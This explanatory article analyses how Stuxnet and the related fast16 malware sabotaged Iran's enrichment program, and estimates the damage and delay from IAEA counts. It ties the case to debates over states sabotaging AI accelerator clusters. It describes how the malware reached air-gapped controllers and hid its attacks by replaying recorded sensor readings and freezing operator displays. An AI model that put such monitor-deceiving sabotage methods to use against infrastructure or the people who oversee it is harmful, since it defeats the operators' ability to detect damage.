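# The sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges and what it suggests about attacks on AI accelerator clusters

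## What is an enrichment centrifuge, and why is it hard to replace?

Between about 2007 and 2021, saboteurs attacked Iran's uranium enrichment program with malware, explosives and a drone. Iran rebuilt each time, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States began bombing the plants openly. Iran enriched its uranium in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each slightly raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium gas. How much an attacker gains by breaking centrifuges depends on how quickly their owner can replace them, which in turn depends on how they work and what goes into them. People have recently begun to cite the attacks on Iran when arguing over whether states might sabotage one another's AI computing centres.

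### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and about 0.7% uranium-235, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel containing a few per cent uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90%. The two isotopes behave alike chemically but differ in weight by a little over 1%, and a centrifuge uses that difference to separate them.

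The uranium first has to be turned into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in weight between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium (Federation of American Scientists, *Separation Theory*). Inside the centrifuge, the gas spins with the cylinder and the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. Small scoops then draw off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 (the product) and another slightly poorer (the tails). One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the gas further. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, a cascade originally held 164 centrifuges.

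Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). The value of a batch is V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is its share of uranium-235. Separative work is the product's mass in kilograms times its value, plus the same quantity for the tails, minus the same quantity for the feed. According to World Nuclear University (2025), a training body for the nuclear industry, a one-gigawatt reactor needs about 20 tonnes of 3.75% fuel a year, which takes 140 tonnes of natural uranium and roughly 120,000 SWU. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about 0.8 SWU a year, so some 150,000 of them would have to run all year to fuel one such reactor.

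Iran never came near that number. It planned 54,000 centrifuges in 2006 and had installed 7,000 by spring 2009, according to *Technical Challenges*, a page on the French physics site La Radioactivité. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) thought that most people would consider the plant a commercial failure. Both wrote for the Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute), a Washington research group founded by David Albright, a physicist and former UN weapons inspector. Many of the published estimates of damage at Natanz come from the Institute. It also argues for tighter sanctions on Iran, which could bias its estimates, though they rely heavily on inspectors' data.

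A plant too small to fuel a reactor can still be large enough to make a bomb, which takes only a few thousand SWU, and most of that work comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235, and enrichment means removing the other 993. (A real plant also loses some of the seven, but the proportions hold.) Reaching 5% removes about 860 of the unwanted atoms, reaching 20% another 105 or so, and reaching 60% another 23. Going from 60% to 90% removes only about four more. The SWU formula gives a similar result: on ordinary assumptions about waste, roughly 99% of the work needed for weapon-grade uranium has already gone into the 60% material. This is why Iran's stock of 60% uranium, which stood at 440.9 kg when the bombing began in June 2025, caused alarm. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* reports that this is enough for ten weapons if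 enriched further, by a yardstick of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects such programs.

### The parts, and the dangerous speeds

The spinning part of a centrifuge is the rotor. In the IR-1, it is a column nearly two metres long, made of four short aluminium tubes connected by three flexible joints called bellows. Albright and Stricker's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* reports that the bellows are made of maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy. A magnetic bearing holds the top of the rotor without touching it, and the bottom turns on a pin. The rotor spins in a vacuum inside a casing, driven by a motor. A device called a frequency converter controls the motor's speed by setting the frequency of its electric current.

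At its nominal speed, the IR-1's rotor turns 1,064 times a second. The rotor wall moves at about 334 metres a second, close to the speed of sound in air, and the force there is more than 200,000 times that of gravity. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites an unnamed official, from a government that tracks the program closely, who said Iran kept its machines below the nominal speed so that fewer would break. An official close to the IAEA said Iran often ran them at 1,007 turns a second.

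A centrifuge is also at risk whenever it starts, stops or changes speed. Every long, thin rotor has critical speeds, at which its rotation matches its natural rate of bending. An otherwise harmless imbalance then bends the rotor further with each turn, much as small, well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing. A short rotor with a single tube can always run below its first critical speed. Iran built two experimental models of this type, the IR-2 and IR-3. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) explains that such machines separate isotopes less well but are less likely to break. A long rotor with bellows does more separation work, but it has to pass through critical speeds on the way up to its working speed and again on the way down. It is safest to pass through them quickly and then leave the machine running, for years if possible. Because the motor drive controls these changes in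 speed, it matters as much to a centrifuge's survival as the strength of its metal.

When one IR-1 breaks apart, the shock wave can also destroy others in its cascade. Each machine therefore carries a vibration sensor, and when the shaking passes a set tolerance, the control system can isolate the machine and send the gas in the cascade to a dump tank. Removing the gas matters because a rotor that slows down with uranium hexafluoride still inside may lose its balance and break.

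Even slight contamination can unbalance a centrifuge rotor. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, recalled that machines kept failing in the early days of the program until a study found that technicians' hands had left clusters of microbes behind during assembly. These were enough to unbalance a rotor, and the machine "was reduced to powder", as La Radioactivité quotes him. Assembly centres therefore do more than put parts together. The interim one that Iran opened in 2021 has separate units for assembly, balancing and quality control, according to an official Iranian video analysed in *Video Walk-Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022).

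### Where the material came from

The IR-1 is Iran's copy of Pakistan's P-1 centrifuge, which was based on a Dutch model that already broke too often. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole the Dutch design in the 1970s from Urenco, the British-German-Dutch enrichment company where he worked. He also stole a German design, which became Pakistan's P-2. His smuggling network passed P-1 designs and components to Iran in the late 1980s and more complete sets of both Pakistani models in the mid-1990s. Officials close to the IAEA put the IR-1's failure rate at up to 10% a year in normal operation. At that rate, a plant with 9,000 centrifuges needs up to 900 replacements a year even without sabotage.

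Iran at first bought what it needed abroad. The IAEA counted about 2,000 components and some sub-assemblies that Iran procured between 1985 and 2002, and Iran also imported high-strength aluminium, maraging steel and machine tools. After Khan's network collapsed and UN sanctions began in 2006, Iran turned to making parts at home, but it still depended on smuggling for the hardest items. The worst shortage was of the steel tubes used to make the IR-1's bellows. Iran was also short of carbon fibre for the rotors of its newer machines. It announced in 2011 that it had begun to make its own fibre, but Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges*, judged it too poor for rotors. They also thought that sanctions had affected Iran's designs. One new model, the IR-4, has carbon-fibre bellows even though these are harder to make than steel ones, most likely because steel was scarce.

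From such evidence, the Institute estimated in early 2011 that Iran had enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total, including those already built. About 9,000 were at Natanz and another 2,000 had already broken, roughly half of them in an unusual spike that many analysts attribute to the Stuxnet malware. By that estimate, Iran could build only 1,000 to 4,000 more, so each loss mattered more than the number of broken machines suggested. The Institute argued this in its February 2011 report, which Iran Times quoted at length.

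Iran later exceeded this ceiling. In August 2013 the outgoing head of its atomic energy organisation gave the total as about 18,000 centrifuges, of which some 1,000 were second-generation machines. That leaves around 17,000 IR-1s, not counting those that had already broken. Albright and Stricker had estimated that Iran would reach the limit unless it obtained more raw material overseas. It may have done so, or its stock may have been larger than they knew. Their figure is best read as a guess at what Iran had in hand in 2011, which makes it useful for judging how a loss looked at the time, but not as a lasting limit on what Iran could build.

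Something similar happened with the advanced machines. In 2011 Albright and Walrond doubted that Iran had enough carbon fibre for thousands of them. Ten years later it had installed only about 2,100, which seemed to support their doubt, although the 2015 nuclear deal had also held the number down. Voûte and Lincy concluded in 2021 that the items once critical were probably no longer choke points, because Iran had learned to make so much itself. By June 2025 Iran had installed more than 14,000 advanced machines. The shortages delayed Iran by years, but the delay became less valuable as Iranian industry improved.

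### The IR-1 against its successors

The most important successors here are the IR-2m, which Iran derived from the P-2, and the later IR-6. Iranian officials quote an ideal output for each model, but real cascades fall well short of it because machines break, leak and run out of step with one another. The estimates for working cascades come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (2021). The numbers of installed machines come from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) and were counted just before the June 2025 strikes.

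| Model | Rotor tubes | Iran's claim (SWU a year) | The Institute's estimate in a working cascade | Installed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Aluminium | 2–3 | 0.5–1.0 | 7,260 |
| IR-2m | Carbon fibre | 4–6 | 3.67 | about 7,060 |
| IR-6 | Carbon fibre | 10 | about 5.25 | about 3,260 |

By the Institute's figures, the IR-2m's installed in June 2025 could produce about 26,000 SWU a year if all of them ran, against perhaps 6,000 for a slightly larger number of IR-1s. Breaking one IR-2m therefore removes as much enrichment capacity as breaking four or five IR-1s. The IR-6's output is less certain. *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) found that it reached only about two thirds of its expected output in cascades. If the expected output was the previous year's figure of 5.25 SWU, the newer machine was producing about 3.5, no better than the IR-2m.

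### The sites and the inspectors

The main sites lie roughly on a line running south from Tehran. Karaj, just west of the capital, had a workshop that made centrifuge parts. Fordow, a deeply buried enrichment plant that Iran began building in secret, is near Qom. Natanz, further south, had three targets: a large underground enrichment plant, a smaller pilot plant above ground where Iran tested new centrifuge models, and a centrifuge assembly centre. Isfahan, the southernmost, has a network of tunnels where the IAEA believes Iran kept much of its uranium enriched to 60%. Diplomats say Isfahan also has an enrichment plant.

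Most of what outsiders know about the damage at Iran's enrichment sites is based on the IAEA's quarterly reports. Inspectors at Natanz counted cascades and sorted them by condition: those receiving uranium gas, those spinning empty under vacuum, those only installed, and those with their centrifuges disconnected. These counts show when many machines go out of service, but much less about why. If a machine breaks and Iran replaces it between two reports, the counts don't change. The inspectors also never saw enough of the control equipment at Natanz to identify its type, which the people who wrote Stuxnet apparently knew.

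Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA gained oversight of centrifuge numbers and parts beyond the enrichment halls. Iran put thousands of machines into storage instead of scrapping them, and it could keep testing advanced models as long as it did not accumulate the uranium they enriched. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, and in early 2021 it stopped letting the IAEA monitor centrifuge production. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2022), the agency had no way to track the manufacture or stocks of centrifuges from June 2022. It could still count the machines in the declared plants until the bombing of June 2025.

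Iran declared the new Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the first bombs fell. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Estimates of Iranian losses are therefore most reliable for the years around 2010 and least reliable for the years after 2021, when the machines were worth most.

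### AI accelerators and clusters

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre GPUs of the American company Nvidia. An AI cluster is a set of thousands of accelerators networked at one site to work on a single task. The comparison with centrifuges comes partly from a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and partly from similarities between the machines. Both work together in large numbers, both must be manufactured very precisely, and a country that cannot make them has to get them, or the materials and parts for them, from abroad. If new chips stopped arriving, the owner of a cluster would face the question that Iran faced over its bellows steel in 2011, which was how many lost machines it could tolerate.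 It is a separate question whether accelerators are as hard to replace as centrifuges or break in similar ways.

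## How did Stuxnet break centrifuges, and how many did it break?

A centrifuge can break if the gas pressure inside its rotor gets too high or if the rotor spins at the wrong speed. Stuxnet, the malware that many analysts blame for the spike in breakages at Natanz around the end of 2009, contained an attack of each kind. Its developers, who by most accounts worked for the United States and Israel, used the pressure attack first and the speed attack in 2009. Both attacks damaged centrifuges by altering the plant's industrial controllers, the small computers that open valves and set motor speeds.

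Most of what outsiders know about these attacks comes from people who analyzed the code after its discovery in 2010. They could work out what it would do to a controller, but they had no access to Natanz to observe its effects there.

### The pressure attack

*Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the American security company Symantec, describes the oldest known version of Stuxnet. Someone submitted this version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The attackers had set up its control servers in November 2005 and disguised them as the website of an internet advertising agency.

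This version spread only through project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers, so somebody had to carry or send an infected file to the right computer. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist who was among the first to analyse Stuxnet, suggested in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers could at that time infect the computers of authorised staff directly.

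The malware recognised Natanz by the labels engineers give to valves and sensors. It checked that the labels followed Natanz's module numbering, and that the centrifuges were arranged in cascades of 164, with 15 stages and the expected number in each stage. It then rated up to 18 cascades and chose the six best matches. Before attacking, it waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about a month. One condition was that a single cascade had been running for more than 35 days, or that all of them had run for a combined total of more than 297 days. The code did no physical damage at any other site.

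The attack targeted the system that isolates vibrating centrifuges, which Iran relied on because its IR-1s broke so often. Each machine had three fast valves to isolate it. Isolating several machines in one stage raises the gas pressure in the others, so each stage also had a relief valve to vent the excess. Langner considered this arrangement unusual and essential, because without it Iran could not have enriched uranium continuously with such fragile machines.

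During an attack, the malware closed the isolation valves on 110 of a cascade's 164 centrifuges and left those on the other 54 open, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*. Gas kept flowing into the open machines but could not leave by its usual route, and the relief valves stayed shut. One condition for ending the attack was that pressure near the cascade's gas inlet reached five times its normal value. The Institute estimates that the normal pressure at the rotor wall is 20 to 30 torr (ordinary air pressure is 760) and that uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr at room temperature. A fivefold rise would bring the gas to 100 to 150 torr, around the point where it would begin to solidify on the spinning wall.

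Analysts disagree about how much damage the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues wrote that closing the valves would have seriously damaged the centrifuges and the plant. Langner pointed out that the code monitored pressure and the state of the centrifuges very closely and could stop early. The attackers could have wrecked hundreds of machines at once by letting the pressure rise, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He concluded that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would fail sooner, often some time after the attack had ended.

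Nobody outside Iran knows whether the pressure attack worked. McDonald and colleagues inferred from the later change of method that it had not fully achieved its purpose, but Langner thought it equally possible that someone wanted to try something new. The attack depended on the exact layout of the cascades, so Iran's later changes to the number of centrifuges and stages would have made it useless.

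### How the later version reached an isolated plant

The pressure version was programmed to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. The attackers had already compiled its successor on 22 June, and it infected its first known computer about 12 hours later. These dates come from Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (updated February 2011), the company's main analysis of the later versions.

The new malware copied itself between Windows computers over local networks and on USB sticks. By 2010 it exploited four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and digital certificates stolen from two hardware companies made parts of it look like legitimate software. Langner took the switch to self-spreading malware to mean that the attackers had lost their direct route to authorised staff, or that firms they could not reach had installed the system that drove the motors.

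The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so a person had to bring the malware in. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. From these records, Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, in five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. The attackers struck in June and July 2009 and again between March and May 2010, and targeted one of the organisations three times. Langner identified contractors as the way in. Their security was weaker than the plant's, but they had legitimate access to its most important systems and would sooner or later connect an infected laptop or USB stick. Symantec also suggested a contractor or an insider but called its scenario speculation. Neither analysis identifies the person or device that carried the malware into the enrichment halls, so the contractor route is a strong inference from the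 pattern of infections.

Langner thought Stuxnet probably left Natanz by the same route, when contractors carried it to their other clients, whose networks were linked to further companies abroad. In a popular account, a programming error let it escape onto the internet in 2010 after an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. Langner showed that this could not have happened, because an infected controller held only the attack code and could not infect a computer. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. On nearly all of them, the malware copied itself but found no centrifuges to attack.

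### The speed attack

The later version attacked the frequency converters that control the centrifuge motors. It again checked the equipment before acting. The controller had to be a particular Siemens type connected to at least 33 converters made by Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Tehran, and the motors had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second. The malware then observed the motors for about 13 days.

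Stuxnet then repeated the same cycle for as long as it remained on the controller. It set the maximum speed to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes and then let the plant return to normal. About 27 days later it ordered the motors down to 2 Hz and back up to 1,064 Hz, which took 50 minutes in total. After another 27 days it started the cycle again.

Speeding up an IR-1 rotor from its design speed of 1,064 Hz to 1,410 Hz would make its wall move at 443 metres a second, and the aluminium tubes can withstand only about 440 to 450. Slowing the rotor down and speeding it up again risks taking it through its critical speeds.

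It is less clear how far either step got. The malware set the Vacon converters to accelerate by only about 0.35 Hz each second. Albright and colleagues calculated that after 15 minutes a rotor would have gone from 1,007 Hz, the speed Iran often used, to 1,324 Hz, or from 1,064 Hz to 1,381 Hz. Both final speeds are below the one at which the tube must fail, though a rotor might reach a damaging resonance on the way. They also thought the slowdown might have lowered the speed by less than 200 Hz before it ended, whereas Langner wrote that it brought the whole cascade almost to a standstill. If Langner is right, every centrifuge would have passed through its critical speeds twice in under an hour, but if Albright and colleagues are right, it might have crossed few or none of them.

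The attackers also left the plant's protection system working. Symantec told the Institute that it had found no code to stop the plant from emptying gas from the centrifuges in an emergency, a step that would have saved some of them. Langner noted that the attackers could have disabled this protection with a small piece of code they had already written for the pressure attack. He called Stuxnet "a low-yield weapon", meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. The schedule fits this view, since attackers who expected to destroy a cascade in the first 15 minutes would have had little reason to prepare a different attack for the following month.

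### Why the operators did not see the cause

In the pressure attack, the malware placed itself between the controller's normal program and the plant's sensors. It recorded 21 seconds of ordinary readings and played them back in a loop while it closed the valves. The control-room screens showed the cascade running normally, and any automatic alarms received the same false data.

Langner found that the speed attack used a much simpler method, though many accounts say it used the same trick. The malware suspended the controller's normal program while it changed the speeds. That program normally updated the memory that the screens read from, so the screens kept showing the last values from before the attack. Since a centrifuge's speed is supposed to stay constant, a frozen number looked right. The malware also switched off the converters' warnings and hid its changes from any engineer who inspected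 the controller's code.

Even so, a careful engineer could have noticed the speed attack. Langner believed that if anyone had suspected the speeds, routine diagnostic tools would eventually have revealed that the normal program was stopping for up to an hour. He also thought staff without ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again. But breakages were common at Natanz, and an engineer who found broken rotors had ordinary explanations to consider first, such as bad parts or poor balancing.

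Another piece of malware from Stuxnet's time probably also falsified what Iranian nuclear staff saw. In April 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a program with components dating back to 2005, and said they thought it had been aimed at Iran's nuclear program (Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*). A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* showed that the malware altered the results of two engineering programs used to simulate explosions, and only when the simulated material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium's normal density is about 19 grams per cubic centimetre, and it exceeds 30 only when an implosion compresses it, as in a nuclear weapon.

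Fast16 also spread to other computers on the same network, so a scientist who repeated a calculation on a second machine would get the same wrong answer. Its developers adapted it to as many as ten versions of the software. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reports that they once added support for an older version after a newer one, and that the researchers suggested the user might have gone back to the old software when the results looked odd.

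SentinelOne's dating would make fast16 two years older than the first known version of Stuxnet, but Kim Zetter's Zero Day article, *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*, treats the two as contemporary. That seems safer, because the attackers had already registered Stuxnet's servers in 2005. Fast16 targeted weapon design and would not have broken any centrifuges.

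### Discovery

VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. Langner thought the later version was discovered because it used so many unknown Windows exploits to spread that it was bound to attract attention. Microsoft and Siemens responded in July, and in August Symantec reported that the malware could hide code on industrial controllers. New infections in Iran vanished from Symantec's data on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the attackers' servers. This ended the attackers' control but not the attacks, because the malware did not need outside instructions.

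Researchers took longer to identify the target. Symantec's dossier still gave a gas pipeline or a power plant as examples of possible targets. The order of the two attacks was also unclear. The 2010 versions still contained the pressure code in disabled form, and Symantec took it for an unfinished addition. Langner at first assumed that the two attacks ran together, and then that the simpler speed attack had come first. It became clear that the attackers had begun with the more complicated pressure attack only when Symantec found the 2007 sample.

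### What the inspectors counted

Albright and colleagues compiled the IAEA's counts in December 2010. The number of installed IR-1s peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. The trouble was concentrated in module A26, a section of the plant with 18 cascades.

| IAEA report | A26 cascades receiving gas | Spinning empty under vacuum | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
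| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 1 at most | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines, the equivalent of six cascades, in late 2009 or early 2010, and inferred that the replaced machines had broken. In August 2010, six of the module's cascades were still neither receiving gas nor under vacuum.

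The Institute had several reasons to suspect Stuxnet. The malware returned the motors to 1,064 Hz, the IR-1's nominal speed, and the highest speed it set, 1,410 Hz, is close to the limit of the IR-1's rotor. The dates also fit, because the number of A26 cascades receiving gas fell between the June and August 2009 reports and, judging by the versions that analysts have recovered, the speed attack could not have begun before early July. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that a virus had been sent to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", but claimed that Iran had stopped it before it did any harm. A few days later, however, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

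Ordinary breakage explains part of the loss, but probably not most of it. At the highest normal rate of 10% a year, a plant with 8,692 machines would lose about 220 in three months, less than a quarter of the 1,000 lost in roughly that time. A faulty batch of parts could also have caused so many failures close together, and the Institute considered whether the machines in A26 had been badly made or assembled. It found this hard to reconcile with the module having run well until the middle of 2009. It would also be odd for Iran to have built its second module worse than its first, A24, which showed no obvious damage.

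The evidence that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges is incomplete. The Institute could not confirm that Natanz used the two makes of frequency converter that the malware looked for, and Iran had bought converters from several other suppliers. Output of enriched uranium also rose in the quarter when Iran disconnected the machines. Iran may only have given priority to the cascades that still worked, and from February to August 2010 it needed more gas than before to make the same amount of product. Langner wrote that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a different cause, since nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. Stuxnet is still the most likely cause of the unusual losses, given their timing, the speeds in its code and Ahmadinejad's admission.

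The number of infected computers does not indicate how much damage Stuxnet did. The March 2010 version accounted for 69% of the infections Symantec traced, but the only clear mass loss of centrifuges in the inspectors' counts came before its release. If Stuxnet caused that loss, it did so with the June 2009 version, which spread less.

Some accounts say Stuxnet broke a fifth or even a quarter of Iran's centrifuges. The first figure matches the 1,804 disconnected machines, which were 21% of the peak number. But disconnected machines are not necessarily broken, and the Institute estimates that about 1,000 were replaced, or 11% to 12% of the peak. A quarter of the peak would be almost 2,200 machines, more than the inspectors found disconnected. That figure may come from comparing the 1,000 replaced machines with the roughly 4,000 that were enriching uranium in the summer of 2010.

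The estimate of 1,000 could be too high if Iran removed some undamaged centrifuges as a precaution, or too low if it replaced broken ones between two counts, in A24 or in the six A26 cascades that were still receiving gas.

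## How much time did Stuxnet cost Iran?

Published estimates of the delay range from zero to five years or more. Even analysts who accept that about 1,000 centrifuges broke disagree about the delay, mostly because they use different baselines and different measures of progress.

A setback is how long an attack delays a program compared with its progress without the attack, so a program can suffer one while it is still growing. Nobody could observe Natanz without Stuxnet, so every estimate of the setback rests on a guess about how fast the plant would have grown. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued that there was no setback, because the plant's performance improved every year in the IAEA's counts. She allowed that it might have improved faster without the attack, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than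 hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes her as finding it "evident that there was no setback during that period". If the plant would have improved faster, though, Iran did lose time. Comparing Natanz with its own past, as Barzashka did, can show that Stuxnet didn't push the plant backwards, but it can't show how much further Iran would have got.

### Three measures of a setback

Analysts can measure Iran's progress by the number of machines installed, the low-enriched uranium produced each month, or the time Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. The same attack can affect these measures by very different amounts.

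The number of installed machines is easy to misread. Iran had 8,856 installed in August 2010, according to The Washington Times (2010), slightly more than before the losses. That is exactly 54 cascades of 164 machines, enough to fill the three modules then in use. But six cascades in module A26 were still neither receiving gas nor under vacuum, so the total probably included machines that were out of service. Because the modules were full, the count could not have risen much further unless Iran had opened another one.

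Monthly output depends on how many centrifuges are running and how well they run. It can rise while the number of working centrifuges falls, if the operators get more out of those still running.

The time needed for a bomb depends on output and also on how much uranium Iran has already enriched. The SWU formula shows how much the existing stock matters. Take a bomb's worth to be 25 kg of uranium-235, the quantity the IAEA uses. Making that much weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU on ordinary assumptions. Starting with uranium already enriched to 3.5%, it takes about 1,500 SWU and some 1,300 kg of the low-enriched gas. At 0.8 SWU a year each, the 4,920 IR-1s that were enriching uranium in May 2009 would have needed about 15 months from natural uranium, but less than five months from low-enriched stock. The 3,772 machines running in August 2010 would have needed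 about 20 months or six months. Losing nearly a quarter of the working machines therefore added less than two months for a country with enough stock, while having the stock saved it more than a year. (These figures leave out the time needed to rearrange the cascades.)

Iran had 839 kg of enriched uranium in 2008, too little for one bomb, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. By November 2010 it had about 7,000 pounds (3,200 kg), which The Washington Times reported was enough for two bombs if Iran enriched it further. By this measure, Iran was much closer to a bomb after Stuxnet than before it, though it might have been closer still without the attack.

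### Lost machines divided by the rate of growth

The simplest way to estimate the delay is to divide the number of centrifuges lost by the net number Iran was adding each month. If a plant grows by *r* machines a month, suddenly loses *L* of them, and then keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches every later total *L*/*r* months late.

Two values for *r* are plausible from the counts, roughly 150 and about 250 machines a month. The lower comes from figures that Albright and colleagues compiled, in which installed cascades rose from 50 or 51 on 12 August 2009 to 53 on 2 November, an increase of 330 to 490 machines in a little under three months. The higher comes from a longer period, from the spring of 2009 to November, when Iran went from about 7,000 machines to 8,692.

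- At 250 machines a month, losing 1,000 costs 4 months.
- At 150 machines a month, losing 1,000 costs about 6.7 months.

The higher rate may better represent an undisturbed plant, because the trouble in A26 had begun by August 2009 and may have slowed the installation of new machines. The number of machines lost is also uncertain. If Iran lost all 1,804 in the disconnected cascades, the delay would be 7 to 12 months.

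Iran's repairs took about as long as this calculation suggests. In the Washington Post article *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, Warrick (2011) reported that IAEA cameras at Natanz recorded workers removing crate after crate of broken equipment. Over about six months, from late 2009 to spring 2010, Iran dismantled more than 10% of its 9,000 centrifuges and brought in hundreds of new ones.

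The calculation assumes that Iran would otherwise have added each replacement machine to the plant. If it had spares in storage that it did not plan to install, the delay was shorter. If it was running out of special steel, as the Institute believed, each lost machine permanently lowered the maximum number it could install. The formula also holds only for things that grow by a constant amount over time, not by a constant percentage.

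### Output before, during and after the losses

Inspectors also counted the machines that were receiving uranium gas. The first and last figures below come from Fox News (2014), and the rest come from Albright and colleagues.

| Date of count | Machines receiving gas | Equivalent in cascades of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 4,920 | 30 |
| 12 August 2009 | 4,592 | 28 |
| 2 November 2009 | 3,936 | 24 |
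| 31 January 2010 | 3,772 | 23 |
| 24 May 2010 | 3,936 | 24 |
| 28 August 2010 | 3,772 | 23 |
| 5 November 2010 | 4,816 | about 29 |

Iran took about 17 months to get back to almost as many working centrifuges as it had in May 2009. Judged by this count alone, the setback was about a year and a half.

Output, by contrast, rose in the quarter of the greatest losses and stayed at about the new level for many months, so Iran was getting more enriched uranium out of each working machine than in the previous autumn. The operators may have favoured their best cascades, or the failing ones may have been producing little even before Iran shut them down. But the plant was still producing well below its designed output.

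As a rough estimate, Iran would have done about 86 more cascade-months of work if it had kept 30 cascades enriching uranium from May 2009 to November 2010. That is a little under three months' output from a plant of that size. A more generous assumption, that all 36 cascades in modules A24 and A26 would have been running from August 2009, gives a loss of about 170 cascade-months, or nearly five months' output from the larger plant.

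Including module A28 could raise the estimate. Iran had installed most of A28's machines by August 2009 but still had not fed any gas into them a year later. If the trouble in A26 caused the delay, and Iran would otherwise have started A28 in early 2010, the loss comes to about six months' output from all 54 cascades. Iran may equally have delayed A28 for unrelated reasons. All these figures are calculated as if every cascade were equally productive and Stuxnet caused the whole shortfall, although ordinary breakage must account for some of it.

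Enrichment was interrupted again in November 2010, when Iran cut off the uranium feed to every cascade at Natanz for several days. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in the subtitle of *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible. Iran gave no reason, and it could have been repairing damage or clearing the malware from its computers. The number of installed machines had fallen by 430 since August. A diplomat quoted by Fox News said that output had dropped between September and early November even though about 1,000 more machines were running. Iran soon resumed steady enrichment, and in February 2011 Warrick reported that the IAEA was expected to report steady or slightly higher production over the past year. The halt itself delayed Iran by at most a week or two.

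### The rival estimates

In June 2012, the New York Times reporter David Sanger revealed much of what the public knows about the American side of the operation, including an estimate by Obama administration officials that it delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. By the linear calculation, Iran would have had to lose 2,700 to 3,600 machines at the slower rate of growth, or 4,500 to 6,000 at the faster one, to be delayed that long. Even if Iran lost every disconnected machine and was adding only 150 a month, the calculation gives a delay of one year, so the officials were either wrong or measuring something else. They may have looked at the number of machines enriching uranium, which did take about a year and a half to recover, or included other covert work against the program. They also had intelligence that outsiders lack, and an interest in making the operation look worthwhile.

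Longer estimates fit the evidence even less well. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, said Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more. Even at 150 machines a month, a five-year delay would mean losing 9,000 machines, more than Iran had. DEBKAfile, an Israeli website, claimed in July 2011 that Iran had scrapped about 5,000 machines to remove the malware. Rashid (2011), in *Iran Rips-and-Replaces Centrifuges Post-Stuxnet*, repeated the claim, but DEBKAfile cited only unnamed Western intelligence sources, and its figure is larger than the total number of machines enriching uranium the previous November.

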